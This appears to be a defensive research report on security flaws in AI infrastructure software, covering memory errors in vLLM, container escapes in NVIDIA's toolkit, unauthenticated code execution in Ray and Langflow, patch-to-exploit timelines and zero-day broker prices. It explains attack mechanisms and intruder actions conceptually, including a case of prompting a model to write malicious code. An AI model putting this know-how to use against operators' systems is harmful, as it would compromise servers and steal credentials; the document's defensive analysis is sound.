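Python is slow, so AI software runs its heavy computation in native code, which programmers write in languages such as C and C++ and compile into instructions for the processor. In these languages, the programmer is responsible for making sure that a program writes only within the memory it has set aside. A buffer overflow occurs when the program writes past the end of that memory and overwrites whatever is stored next. An attacker who controls the extra data can sometimes replace an address that the program is about to jump to, and so take control of the program.

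Operating systems make this harder by placing parts of a program at random addresses each time it starts, a defence called address space layout randomisation (ASLR). The attacker then has to guess where to jump, and a wrong guess usually just crashes the program.

CVE-2026-22778 in vLLM shows how an attacker can get around this defence. Some models accept images and video as well as text. If someone sent vLLM an invalid image, the image library produced an error message containing a memory address, and vLLM passed the message on to the sender. According to NVD, this address cut the number of guesses needed from 4 billion to about eight. That is a drop from roughly 2³² to 2³, so the error message revealed about 29 of the 32 bits of randomness.

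The overflow was in FFmpeg, a widely used third-party media library. vLLM decodes video with a library called OpenCV, which includes its own copy of FFmpeg. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* explains that FFmpeg's decoder for JPEG2000, an image format, stores a picture's brightness and colour in separate areas of memory, and the brightness area is larger. A file can specify which area each kind of data goes into. The decoder did not check whether the data would fit, so a file could send the brightness data to the smaller area and overflow it. The leaked address made it practical to turn the overflow into code execution.

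The flaw threatened only servers that accepted video. vLLM's developers fixed it in version 0.14.1 by removing memory addresses from error messages and updating OpenCV. Operators who couldn't upgrade could turn off their video models. Other companies whose products include vLLM then had to add the fix. NVD published its record on 2 February 2026, and Red Hat was still adding security updates for its own AI products to that record on 29 June.

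Memory errors recur because native libraries are large and often old, and each error needs its own fix. Correcting FFmpeg's JPEG2000 decoder does not fix errors in the code that reads other video formats. A file format can be dangerous even if it does not contain code. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found six cases of memory corruption in software that reads model files, even though some of the formats are supposed to be safe. The paper's main example probably only lets an attacker crash a program with a corrupt file, and many other memory errors also allow only a crash.

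### Container escapes

A container shares its host's operating system kernel, and a program inside it that uses a GPU needs a connection to the host's driver. On most NVIDIA systems, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit makes this connection. The toolkit runs on the host with high privileges but uses files and settings from the container. A small mistake in the toolkit can therefore let a stranger who made the container take control of the host.

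Tenable's *CVE-2024-0132* describes a mistake of this sort in the toolkit's default configuration, in versions up to 1.16.1. It is a "time-of-check time-of-use" flaw, in which an attacker can change something after a program checks it but before the program uses it. For example, a path that led to a harmless file when the program checked it may lead somewhere else when the program opens it. In this case, a specially made container could gain access to the host's files.

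NVIDIA released a patch for its Container Toolkit in 2024, but the security company Trend Micro analysed it that October and found it incomplete. The Hacker News' *NVIDIA Container Toolkit Vulnerability* (2025) reports that NVIDIA fixed the remaining flaw, tracked separately as CVE-2025-23359, in version 1.17.4 in February 2025. Operators who relied on the first patch were therefore vulnerable for months.

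In *CVE-2025-23359*, a message to a public security mailing list, Yupeng (2025) traced the bypass to the toolkit's support for CUDA forward compatibility, which lets a container bring newer NVIDIA libraries than the host has. After the fix, applications that need this feature have a workaround, but it can cause trouble when the same container runs on machines with different driver versions, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23359*.

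The same feature caused the NVIDIAScape flaw, which Wiz reported in May 2025 at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest. When a container started, the toolkit ran a helper program on the host to set up forward compatibility. The helper had high privileges, but it took some of its settings, known as environment variables, from the container, and on Linux these can make a program load extra code. The helper's working folder was the container's file system, so the container could also supply that code. NVIDIA published its fix on 15 July, and operators who could not upgrade could switch the helper off. A lab that had upgraded to version 1.17.4 in February had to upgrade again, to 1.17.8.

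Wiz analysed more than 100,000 cloud environments and estimated that about 37% could be vulnerable to NVIDIAScape, according to the trade publication SC Media. That figure mostly shows how common the affected toolkit is, since many of those organisations presumably run only containers they trust.

The toolkit is likely to keep producing flaws like these, because its purpose is to cross the boundary that isolates a container. Each new convenience feature for GPU users makes a privileged program process more input that an outsider may have prepared. Wiz concludes that containers are not a strong security barrier, and advises operators to put at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, between customers.

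### Interfaces that run code by design

Ray is one of many AI programs designed to run other people's code. Langflow and Flowise, for example, are tools for building AI workflows that can include code from their users. The flaw in such a program is that it doesn't check who is asking it to run code, or doesn't limit what they can ask for.

Wang and colleagues describe CVE-2024-5480, a flaw in PyTorch. When a training job runs on many machines, PyTorch lets one machine call a function on another and get back the result. But it did not sufficiently check which function was being called. An attacker who controlled one worker could therefore run any command on the machine in charge of the job, and quickly take over the whole job.

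They also describe a weakness in Ray 2.9.1, separate from the dashboard. Ray's client and server exchanged pickles without authentication, so anyone who reached the server could run code on it. An attacker who had taken over the server could then send malicious pickles to the developers who connected to it, spreading the break-in from the cluster to their own machines.

The fix is to require authentication and restrict what each user can run. Adding this late is unpopular because it breaks every existing script that connects without a password, which may be partly why Ray's developers made tokens optional before making them the default. New projects tend to start on one developer's laptop, where a password seems pointless, and someone else later puts them on a network.

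### How common each kind is

Wang and colleagues have published one of the more detailed counts of flaws in AI software. They collected 4,157 reports from vulnerability databases, huntr and security companies, then removed duplicates, irrelevant reports and those from before ChatGPT's release. Two researchers independently assigned a cause to each of the remaining 597, and a third settled disagreements. The first two researchers' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.65 in a trial run and rose to 0.91 after they clarified their categories. The final sample contains 529 vulnerabilities in 77 open-source projects.

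The table below shows the groups most relevant to code execution. Some rows combine several of the study's categories.

| Kind of flaw in Wang and colleagues' sample | Number | Share of 529 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty or missing access control | 89 | 16.8% |
| Command or code injection | 43 | 8.1% |
| Unsafe deserialization when loading a model | 28 | 5.3% |
| Memory errors, including those in model-file parsers | 15 | 2.8% |
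| A model's output run as code | 11 | 2.1% |
| Code hidden in prompt templates | 7 | 1.3% |
| Unsafe messages or remote calls in distributed training | 4 | 0.8% |

Most of the access-control flaws do not let anyone run code. A typical one let a user of one organisation edit another organisation's prompts. The other rows in the table add up to 108 flaws, or about a fifth of the sample. The share of flaws that allow code execution is probably higher, because some path traversal flaws, the largest group in the study at 22.9%, may also allow it. Path traversal lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, and an attacker who can write files can sometimes plant code. The study has no category for container escapes, presumably because it covered AI projects and not the systems underneath them.

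Injection is the most common entry that clearly involves running code. It is the mistake in the invented example of the inference server and the model name, and programmers have been making it for decades. It has little to do with AI, but a newer variation occurs when an application runs code that a language model has written. In CVE-2023-39662, a flaw in the library LlamaIndex, an attacker could prompt the model to write malicious code, which the application would then run.

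About two-thirds of the sample, 348 of the 529, came from huntr, so the numbers partly reflect what bounty hunters look for. Web applications are also easier to test than a GPU cluster. Both could help explain why the study found 210 flaws in applications and front ends but only 21 in software for serving models. The count of four flaws in distributed training is certainly too low by now, since Oligo's findings alone would more than double it.

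*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) used a different source and found similar proportions. In 295 GitHub security advisories about packages for language models, code injection was the most frequent weakness, with 24 cases (8.1%), followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization with 22 each (7.5%). This study found no weakness unique to language models, whereas Wang and colleagues class 18.5% of their sample as specific to them. The two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues count a pickle flaw as specific to language models if the attacker delivers it in a model file, even though the programming error is an old one. This is fairly good news for defenders, because most of these errors have long had known remedies.

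Unsafe loading is more prominent in developers' own reports. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) classified security problems that developers had raised in AI projects, and 85 of the 229 reports about code execution concerned unsafe deserialization of files. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) also found that unsafe deserialization and injection were widespread in code on model-hosting sites, particularly Hugging Face and PyTorch Hub. But it used programs that search code for risky patterns, and attackers can't always exploit those patterns.

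All of these counts depend on where people look for flaws. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) describes a tool that sends many overlapping requests to vLLM and SGLang. The tool found 15 flaws, 10 of which the developers confirmed. The flaws included crashes, requests that slowed down other users' requests, and failures to keep users' cached data separate. Ordinary tests that send one request at a time would have missed many of them.

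Wang and colleagues also examined 63,243 services that anyone on the internet could reach, and found that 45.6% had at least one known vulnerability that an attacker could exploit remotely. Three popular programs, Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify, accounted for over 90% of these, so the figure is weak evidence about the custom systems of a large lab.

### Which flaws a safer design removes

Unsafe messages between workers are the easiest of these flaws to remove. Meta and Modular replaced pickle with formats that hold only data, so those messages can no longer carry code. NVIDIA's approach is weaker because TensorRT-LLM still loads pickles from anyone with the secret key. An attacker who takes over one worker can presumably read the key and use it to attack the others.

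Leaving out authentication is also a design decision that maintainers can reverse. If a program won't start without a password or token, an operator can no longer expose it by forgetting to turn authentication on. Authentication code has bugs too, but an attacker then has to find one.

The flaws in model loading can only be partly fixed. Storing weights as plain data removes the pickle problem, but researchers keep inventing models that need new code, which someone has to supply. In October 2025, Unit 42 counted more than a hundred Python libraries that models on Hugging Face relied on, almost 50 of which used Hydra in some way. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* found that many frameworks download and load models through the same few functions, so making those functions safer could protect several frameworks at once. Approved lists, like the one in NeMo, would be a good start, but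 operators who want to run models with custom code will still have to decide whose code to trust.

Memory errors and container escapes will need repeated patching for the foreseeable future. Languages such as Rust prevent most buffer overflows, but no lab is going to rewrite FFmpeg, OpenCV and its GPU drivers in one of them. Labs have to install fixes as others release them, including for libraries they may not know they have. Running each customer's containers in a separate virtual machine makes an escape much less useful to an attacker, but the operator then has to keep the virtualisation software patched too.

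## How known flaws are exploited before the patch is installed

A new patch protects the operators who install it but usually puts everyone else in more danger, because anyone can then look up roughly where the flaw is. Before the patch comes out, an attacker has to search a large body of code to find it.

### How attackers learn from a patch

A maintainer normally announces a flaw in an advisory, a short notice that names the affected program and versions, and usually the component at fault. Operators need these details to tell whether the flaw affects them, but some advisories also contain almost everything an attacker needs to write an exploit. *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), from the cloud security company Sysdig, describes an advisory for LMDeploy, a toolkit from Shanghai AI Laboratory for serving models. The advisory named the faulty file and the relevant parameter, explained the cause, and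 included a sample of the vulnerable code. Sysdig recorded an attack on one of its decoy servers within 13 hours of the advisory's publication, although no exploit was public at the time.

Attackers can also study the patch. In an open-source project, anyone can compare the old code with the new and see the few lines that changed. If the new lines check that a model's name is on an approved list, the old version presumably accepted any name. The comparison is harder for a closed product, because the attacker has only the compiled program, but skilled people do it routinely.

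The attacker then needs to find a system that still runs the old version. Search services such as Shodan and Censys connect to addresses all over the internet and record which program answers, often with its version number. An attacker can search their records or run a similar scan. Using a little-known program therefore offers little protection. Someone attacked LMDeploy even though it has about a tenth as many followers on GitHub as popular inference servers like vLLM.

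Maintainers could publish less about a flaw, but this also has drawbacks. Hugging Face's vague release note about the Transformers flaw, for example, gave operators little reason to install the patch quickly. In an open-source project, a vague advisory also hides less, because the corrected code is public.

Attackers and operators often learn of a flaw at the same time. An early study on Google Cloud's blog found that 59% of patches came out on the day the flaw was disclosed. The attacker then has to write an exploit and find a target, while the operator has to notice the advisory, test the new version and install it.

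### Ready-made exploits

People can often use an exploit without the skill needed to write one. Once working exploit code is public, other people add it to toolkits such as Metasploit, a free program with a library of exploits. The user picks an exploit, enters the target's address and runs it. Automated scanners work through long lists of addresses in much the same way, so one person can try a flaw on thousands of servers without understanding it.

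VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks exploits, counted more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 flaws with 2025 CVE numbers. But AI-generated code accounted for much of the growth over the previous year, and some of that code didn't work.

A public exploit does not reliably lead to attacks. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, studied flaws disclosed in 2023 and found no consistent link between the release of an exploit and the timing of attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Of the flaws with at least one public exploit or demonstration, 72% had no known attacks.

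How hard a flaw is to exploit seems to matter more. Mandiant compared an authentication flaw in a WordPress payment plugin with a buffer overflow in Fortinet's remote-access software. Attackers exploited the plugin soon after an exploit became available, because the attack was simple enough to automate. They took much longer to exploit the Fortinet flaw, even though it attracted immediate attention and had public exploits, because they had to overcome address randomisation and other defences and the attack was less reliable.

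Many flaws in AI software resemble the one in the payment plugin. Langflow, for example, already has a feature that runs code, so an attacker who finds the login check missing or broken hardly needs an exploit. The memory error in vLLM's video decoding is closer to the Fortinet case. An operator with both kinds of flaw to fix should probably start with those that are simple to exploit, even if the severity scores are the same.

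Cyentia's older study *Prioritization to Prediction* compared how fast several hundred organisations fixed flaws with how fast attacks appeared. Defenders seemed to gain ground on attackers when exploit code came out after the patch, and to lose ground when it came out before.

### How long attackers take

Mandiant has published estimates of the time to exploit going back to 2018. Each estimate is the average number of days between a patch's release and the first known exploitation, across a set of exploited flaws. Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws* gives the figures up to 2022, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) gives the two most recent.

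| Period | Mandiant's average time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2020–early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

A negative number means that, on average, exploitation began before the patch came out. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) takes the latest figure, −7 days, to mean that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists. But Mandiant's average includes zero-days, which are by definition exploited before a patch exists, so the figure doesn't show that patching always comes too late.

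Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers exploit ten flaws in a year. Seven are zero-days, each exploited 25 days before its patch, and three are n-days, each exploited 35 days after. The average time from patch to exploitation is (7 × −25 + 3 × 35) ÷ 10, or −7 days. But an operator who installed every patch within a month would have been safe from all three n-days.

The invented mix of seven zero-days to three n-days matches Mandiant's data for 2023, when 97 of the 138 flaws were zero-days. The n-days alone are a better guide to how quickly operators need to patch, and their time to exploitation has fallen less sharply than the average. Of the 93 n-days in the 2021–2022 study, attackers first exploited 29 within a month of disclosure and 23 only after six months. Mandiant's researchers thought attackers might even have taken slightly longer to exploit n-days than in the previous study,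 while a high proportion of zero-days pulled the overall average down. In 2023, attackers exploited nearly all the n-days within six months, most often in the first month.

The average in the 2021–2022 study also depends heavily on seven flaws that had no patch. Mandiant had to choose an end date for them, which raised the average from 20 days to 32. The first attacks on a flaw often go unnoticed or unpublished, so the true intervals are probably shorter than the recorded ones.

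VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports a very different result for a similar measure. It covers 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026, and it counts time from the publication of the CVE record.

| First evidence of exploitation | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day the CVE record appeared | 116 | 23.4% |
| 1–31 days later | 75 | 15.2% |
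| 32–365 days later | 156 | 31.5% |
| 1–2 years later | 56 | 11.3% |
| 2–4 years later | 37 | 7.5% |
| More than 4 years later | 55 | 11.1% |

VulnCheck's median time to exploitation was 80 days after publication, down from 120 days in 2025. Mandiant's use of a mean instead of a median can't explain why its figure is earlier. VulnCheck's mean would be even later than its median, because a few flaws exploited four or more years after publication would raise it considerably.

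Most of the difference between Mandiant's and VulnCheck's figures probably comes from which flaws each counted. In its studies of 2021–2022 and 2023, Mandiant counted only flaws disclosed in those years. A 2021 flaw first exploited in 2026 would be missing from Mandiant's average but would appear in VulnCheck's table, where about 30% of the flaws had been public for more than a year. VulnCheck also includes a wider range of flaws. A third of those it listed were in content management systems, many of them in WordPress plugins.

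The starting dates differ too. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) uses the CVE record's publication date as a proxy for the day defenders learn of a flaw. Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher behind these counts, told Infosecurity Magazine that the reality is more complex. LMDeploy's developers, for example, published their advisory two days before the CVE record appeared.

Mandiant and VulnCheck agree more closely on the trend than on how early exploitation happens. Between 2024 and 2025, Mandiant's average time to exploit fell from −1 to −7 days, and VulnCheck's share of flaws exploited by the day of publication rose from 23.6% to about 29%. That share fell in the first half of 2026, a period Mandiant's latest edition doesn't cover. The number of flaws exploited within a month of publication has stayed at roughly 200 per half-year since 2024, although the number of CVEs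 has grown sharply.

Sysdig's director of threat research told SC Media in 2026 that attackers had taken 23 days on average to exploit a flaw in 2025 and now took hours. The figures for 2025 alone therefore include averages of −7 and 23 days and a median of 120 days, none of which is a safe deadline for installing a patch.

VulnCheck's table better shows how much fast patching can help. Attackers first exploited 379 of the flaws after the CVE record appeared, and 75 of those within 31 days. If a patch was available at publication, an operator who installed it within a month would have been ahead of the first known attack in about 80% of these cases. However, operators can't know in advance which flaws belong to the other 20%.

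Attackers also keep exploiting a flaw long after the first attack. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server as a zero-day in 2025, and three more exploited it after Microsoft released patches in late July. A flaw like this lowers Mandiant's average, but patching could still have protected some of the victims.

### Attacks that faster patching would have stopped

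Of VulnCheck's 495 flaws, 28 were in AI products, including Langflow, Flowise, Ray, LiteLLM and Ollama. VulnCheck saw attackers use ten of them against its own decoys, which are real servers running vulnerable software. Attacks on these decoys are good evidence that someone is trying to exploit a flaw, but they don't show how many organisations the attackers got into.

Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows, has one of the longest records of such attacks. In versions before 1.3.0, a function that checks users' code also ran it without requiring a login (CVE-2025-3248). The developers fixed the flaw in spring 2025, and CISA confirmed that May that attackers were exploiting it.

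More than a year later, attackers were still finding servers without the fix. *Langflow Exploited to Build Custom DDoS Gafgyt Botnets* (Cashdollar, 2026) describes attacks that Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, observed in July 2026. The attackers installed a new version of Gafgyt, an old family of malicious programs that flood a target with traffic until it stops working. AI servers suit this purpose because they tend to have fast connections, and company firewalls often trust their outgoing traffic.

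The program had no cryptocurrency miner and couldn't spread to other machines. It also had no means of surviving a restart, so restarting the server would presumably have removed it, but the attackers could have reinstalled it if the server was still unpatched. Cashdollar doesn't say how many servers they captured. All of the owners could have prevented the capture by installing an upgrade that had been available for over a year.

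An operator who fixed that flaw and then stopped upgrading would not have been safe for long. VulnCheck has seen attackers use two newer Langflow flaws, CVE-2026-0769 and CVE-2026-5027, to steal credentials, install miners and try to reach other machines. When VulnCheck published its report, neither was in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, the US government's list of exploited flaws. Only 12 of the 61 flaws that VulnCheck saw attackers use against its decoys were in the catalogue. Patching the listed flaws first is sensible, but an AI lab that patches only those will miss many that attackers are using.

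CVE-2025-59528 is a similar flaw in Flowise, another workflow builder. Flowise lets users enter settings for connecting to outside tools, and it ran part of those settings as code without checking them. Its developers released a fix in September 2025. The first reports of exploitation appeared roughly half a year later, in April 2026. At that time, more than 12,000 copies of Flowise were reachable from the internet, though some were presumably up to date and therefore not vulnerable.

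CVE-2025-62593 is a flaw in how Ray blocked requests from web browsers, separate from the missing password check behind ShadowRay. Ray checked a label that browsers send with each request, but some browsers let a web page change the label. A developer running Ray who visited a malicious website could therefore end up running the attacker's code. Ray's maintainers disclosed the flaw in November 2025 and fixed it in version 2.52.0. Reports that attackers were exploiting it followed in August 2026.

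The attack on this flaw targeted developers' own machines, so the number of Ray servers on the internet is a poor measure of who was at risk. An ordinary firewall would not have helped, because the request came from a browser already running behind it. Anyone who had upgraded in the previous eight months or so would have been safe.

The delays in the Flowise and Ray cases are measured to the first reports of attacks, so the real delays may be shorter. Someone may have exploited either flaw unnoticed for months before those reports. Even so, patching within a week or two would probably have been enough in both cases.

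### Attacks that began within hours

The attack on LMDeploy left operators much less time. LMDeploy serves models that accept images, which users can supply as web addresses. The server fetched any address it received without checking where it led, so an outsider could use it to send requests to private services on the same network. This kind of flaw, called server-side request forgery, can expose passwords that enable a more serious attack, though it does not itself let the attacker run code.

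The attacker made ten requests to Sysdig's decoy in an eight-minute session on 22 April 2026. In the first, the attacker tried to obtain login credentials from the cloud provider's internal service. In later requests, the attacker looked for databases and administrative pages on the server, tested whether the server could contact the outside world, and tried a command that disconnects parts of a larger LMDeploy installation. Sysdig concludes that the attacker was using the model server to explore the network behind it, not just confirming that the flaw existed.

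Sysdig's figure of 12 hours and 31 minutes depends on which disclosure date is used. LMDeploy's developers published an advisory in their own repository on 18 April. The CVE record followed on 20 April, and GitHub added the advisory to its main list on 21 April. Sysdig counts from 21 April because people can't easily search advisories in individual repositories.

| Starting point | Time to the first observed attack |
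|---|---|
| Advisory in LMDeploy's own repository | About 3 days 12 hours |
| CVE record | About 30 hours |
| GitHub's main advisory list | About 12.5 hours |

Sysdig's choice makes sense for operators in general, but an organisation that depends on a program can subscribe to its repository. In this case, that would have given it three more days, provided the fixed version was already available. However, Sysdig set up the decoy only after the advisory reached the main list, so it could not have seen any earlier attack. The evidence is also limited to one session against a server with nothing to steal. It shows that someone could build an attack that quickly, but not how many real servers were attacked as quickly.

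The same month, attackers also exploited a flaw in the LiteLLM gateway within 36 hours of its disclosure, according to SC Media. The flaw was an SQL injection, in which text from an outsider becomes part of a command to a database. It is the same kind of mistake as pasting a model's name into an operating-system command. Sysdig's research director contrasted the precision of this attack with an incident in March, when a malicious LiteLLM package collected whatever credentials it could find.

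Weekly patching is quick by most standards, but it could easily have been too late to stop either attack. Sysdig also thinks that AI models are making attacks this fast more common by turning advisories into exploits. Operators who can't install a patch within hours need another way to block the attack in the meantime. For LMDeploy, they could have turned off image input or put a filter in front of the server to remove the web addresses.

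### What intruders did after getting in

Microsoft (2026) investigated break-ins at three organisations' AI systems. The first involved a LiteLLM gateway. Microsoft thinks the intruder probably combined CVE-2026-42271, which lets a logged-in user run commands, with CVE-2026-48710, a flaw in the Starlette web library that can let someone bypass the login. Neither flaw alone would have let someone without an account take control of the server.

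The intruder first read the settings of the running gateway, which included keys for model providers, the gateway's master key, and the address and password of its database. They then used the password to copy more keys from the database. They installed a program disguised as an ordinary Linux service, removed other criminals' mining software, and prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency. Finally, they added their own login key so they could return.

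By that point, a patch alone would have left the intruder with a working login key and every stolen credential. Microsoft's account doesn't say when the break-in happened, so it is unclear whether faster patching would have prevented it.

The intruder in the second case wanted only credentials and targeted RAGFlow, a program that lets models search an organisation's documents. The intruder changed the program so that whenever someone entered a new key for a model provider, RAGFlow sent a copy to the intruder. An operator who noticed the theft and entered replacement keys would have exposed those too. Microsoft could not tell which flaw the intruder had used.

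In the third case, the intruder got into Kestra, a system for running automated workflows, probably by using CVE-2026-49869 to bypass its login. They created a workflow that ran their own commands and used it to read the settings of other containers on the machine. Those settings can contain passwords and cloud keys. The intruder also installed a cryptocurrency miner. Microsoft does not say how many other organisations suffered similar attacks.

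### How far this applies to a frontier lab

Most of these attackers wanted computing power or API keys and scanned for any server they could use. A frontier lab's main inference servers are unlikely to be running an old copy of Langflow that anyone on the internet can reach, so the counts of exposed servers are a poor measure of a lab's own risk.

The evidence about speed is more relevant, because a patch reveals as much to a government's hackers as to a criminal. Hackers who have chosen a lab in advance can be faster still. They can find out which open-source programs the lab uses, for example from its job advertisements or its employees' public code, and watch those projects for fixes. They don't have to scan the internet for a target, and they have no reason to try their exploit first on a stranger's decoy computer, where a security company would see it.

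In other ways a lab is better off. The flaws in these cases were mostly simple. Against a well-configured network, an attacker may need several harder ones, which take longer to exploit. A lab can afford engineers who read advisories on the day they appear. Some of its software is also private, so no public advisory or code change will reveal the flaws in it.

These cases probably apply most directly to a lab's peripheral systems, such as experimental tools and researchers' laptops. Cashdollar warns that teams often set up experimental tools like Langflow in production or test networks without proper firewalls or patching. This seems at least as likely at an AI lab as elsewhere, because its researchers try so many of these tools. Even a forgotten workflow builder with nothing else of value can contain keys that work on other systems. A researcher's laptop running an old version of Ray would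 have been vulnerable to the malicious website even if the lab protected its GPU clusters well.

None of these attacks is known to have led to the theft of a frontier model's weights, but this is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened. Cryptocurrency miners and traffic floods are easy to notice, whereas someone stealing weights would try to leave no sign. Kutscher reports that the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 went undetected for a median of 14 days, but the median for espionage was 122 days. If an attacker quietly used one of this summer's flaws against a lab, the lab might not know yet.

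## How zero-days are found, traded and kept secret

A zero-day has no patch or advisory to learn from, so anyone who wants one has to find the flaw themselves or get it from someone who has. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study of secret exploits, cite estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per 1,000 lines of code, falling by a factor of 10 to 100 after thorough review. At those rates, a well-reviewed program of a million lines would still contain 30 to 2,000 bugs. Not all bugs are vulnerabilities, and some vulnerabilities are useless to an attacker.

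### Searching for flaws

The most direct method is to read the program's code. A researcher usually starts where the program takes input from outsiders and follows that input towards operations that could do harm, such as writing to memory, running a command or loading a saved object. Along the way, they look for assumptions the programmer didn't check. In the invented inference server, for example, the programmer assumed that a model's name would contain only a name.

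Reading code works well for finding mistakes that produce no visible fault, such as a missing password check. Charrier and colleagues point out that vendors struggle to detect design flaws because the software does what its designers intended. But reading code is slow, especially for a closed product, where the researcher has only the compiled program.

Some attackers may be stealing source code to help them find zero-days. In 2025, hackers linked to China used malware called BRICKSTORM to target technology companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code and development documents. Charrier and colleagues suggest that the hackers could use these to find new flaws in the companies' products, though they don't name any flaw found this way. Stealing the code for an AI lab's private serving software would likewise make that software easier to attack.

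Fuzzing requires much less understanding of the program. A fuzzer feeds the program many random or altered inputs and records the ones that make it crash. Many fuzzers also detect when an input reaches new code, and alter that input further to go deeper. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) describes ClusterFuzz, a collection of fuzzers that Google uses to test its Chrome browser. ClusterFuzz can rate the severity of the flaws it finds and file them in Chrome's bug database, with only a cursory check by a person.

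Fuzzers are good at finding memory errors, because these often make a program crash. They usually don't detect a missing password check, because the program keeps running normally. This may partly explain why fuzzing often finds different flaws from manual analysis, a difference Ablon and Bogart note.

A researcher can also look for flaws similar to one that has already been fixed. Programmers repeat mistakes, and a fix may close one route to the faulty code but leave another open, as NVIDIA's first patch for its container toolkit did. In 2015, the security company Zimperium disclosed flaws in Stagefright, Android's media library, that let an attacker take over a phone by sending it a media message. Herr and colleagues report that the patch for the original flaw left many related ones in place, and that more than one party independently found several of these. When a maintainer fixes a serious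 flaw, operators should probably expect more patches for the same component.

### Turning a crash into an exploit

A crash shows only that something went wrong. To turn a memory error into an exploit, an attacker has to control what the program writes and where, then make the program use the altered data in a way that runs the attacker's code. The exploit also has to get past defences such as address randomisation and work nearly every time, because a failed attempt may crash the server and alert its owner.

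Charrier and colleagues describe an exploit for Samsung phones in which most of the work was unusually easy. The attackers hid it in image files, which they apparently sent over WhatsApp. A flaw in Samsung's image library let them choose what to write to memory and where. The image format helped them predict how the phone would arrange its memory, and Samsung had built the library without a defence that limits where a program can jump. One flaw was therefore enough to reach all the photos and videos in the phone's media store. Google has not confirmed that anyone used this flaw before Samsung patched it, but attackers used two similar ones as zero-days.

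In Ablon and Bogart's data, the median time from finding an exploitable flaw to having a fully working exploit was 22 days. Nearly a third of the exploits took a week or less, a tenth took more than 90 days, and the slowest took 955. These figures exclude the time spent searching for the flaw.

Attackers often need several flaws because a well-designed system has several barriers. In late 2025, Google obtained an exploit for SonicWall's remote-access appliances that used one flaw to get past the login, a second to run code in a restricted account and a third to gain root access. Only the third was a zero-day. SonicWall had patched the first in January 2025 and had patched the second in March 2024, silently and without a CVE number.

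Google had seen attackers use the zero-day only together with the second flaw. An appliance with the March 2024 update would therefore have resisted this attack, even though its owner had no patch for the zero-day. The zero-day would still have been useful to an attacker who found another way to run code on the appliance, but the case shows that patching known flaws can stop some attacks that use unknown ones.

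### Who obtains zero-days

Some governments, criminal groups and security companies employ their own researchers to find zero-days. Others buy from brokers, who pay researchers for exploits and resell them, often to governments. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, explains that brokers don't tell the vendor about a flaw, because the exploit would lose its value once a patch came out.

Commercial surveillance vendors sell finished spyware, so their customers don't need to know how the exploits inside it work. A Google engineer said most of the companies his team tracks sell mainly to governments, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). A government without skilled hackers can therefore use zero-days if it can pay for them.

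States can also obtain flaws in ways that private buyers can't. China, for example, requires people who find flaws to tell the state before the vendor, so it gets flaws without having to find or buy them. Google attributed at least ten of the zero-days exploited in 2025 to Chinese espionage groups, twice as many as in 2024, but its figures don't show whether the groups got any of them through this rule. Google's analysts also think these groups have become better at sharing exploits with one another.

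In the United States, officials from several agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to keep a flaw secret or disclose it to the developer. Herr and colleagues explain that this decision depends partly on how likely someone else is to find the same flaw and use it against Americans.

People also steal zero-days. Underhill reports in *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Brokerage* that the US Treasury has imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, a Russian broker, in a case involving stolen exploits. The security company Rescana identifies the thief as an insider, Peter Williams, and says investigators traced $1.3 million in cryptocurrency between him and the broker. An organisation that holds zero-days can therefore put others at risk even if it never uses them.

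### What zero-days cost

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* put the price of a zero-day at $10,000 to $2.5 million in 2024. The top of that range is now out of date, at least for phones.

| Broker | Target | Highest advertised price |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdfense | iPhone | $7 million |
| Crowdfense | Android phone | $5 million |
| Crowdfense | WhatsApp or iMessage | $8 million |
| Crowdfense | Telegram | $4 million |
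| Advanced Security Solutions | Telegram, Signal or WhatsApp | $2 million |
| Operation Zero | Phone exploit chains | $20 million |

The prices for Crowdfense and Advanced Security Solutions come from the news site Red Hot Cyber, and ForkLog confirms that Crowdfense still advertises the same amounts for phones. The highest prices are for exploits that take over a phone without its owner clicking on anything. Operation Zero's figure comes from SecurityWeek, which reported it when Crowdfense was still advertising no more than $3 million. Operation Zero's chief executive said at the time that his competitors were probably paying more than they advertised.

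It is hard to know what brokers actually pay, because advertised prices are maximums and brokers have an interest in attracting attention, but their budgets seem large. *Crowdfense is offering a larger 30M USD exploit acquisition program* (Paganini, 2024) reports that Crowdfense set aside $30 million for exploits, up from $10 million in 2019. According to ForkLog, Google paid about $17 million in rewards for reported flaws in all of 2025, enough to buy only two iPhone exploits at Crowdfense's top price.

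Red Hot Cyber attributes the rise in prices partly to greater demand and partly to better security, which makes modern devices harder to break into. Ablon and Bogart found that scarcity accounts for more of an exploit's price than the labour of writing it does. In 2017, they concluded that a serious attacker could get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. That is no longer obviously true of an up-to-date iPhone, but it is probably still true of most AI software, for which researchers have accepted much smaller prizes in public contests.

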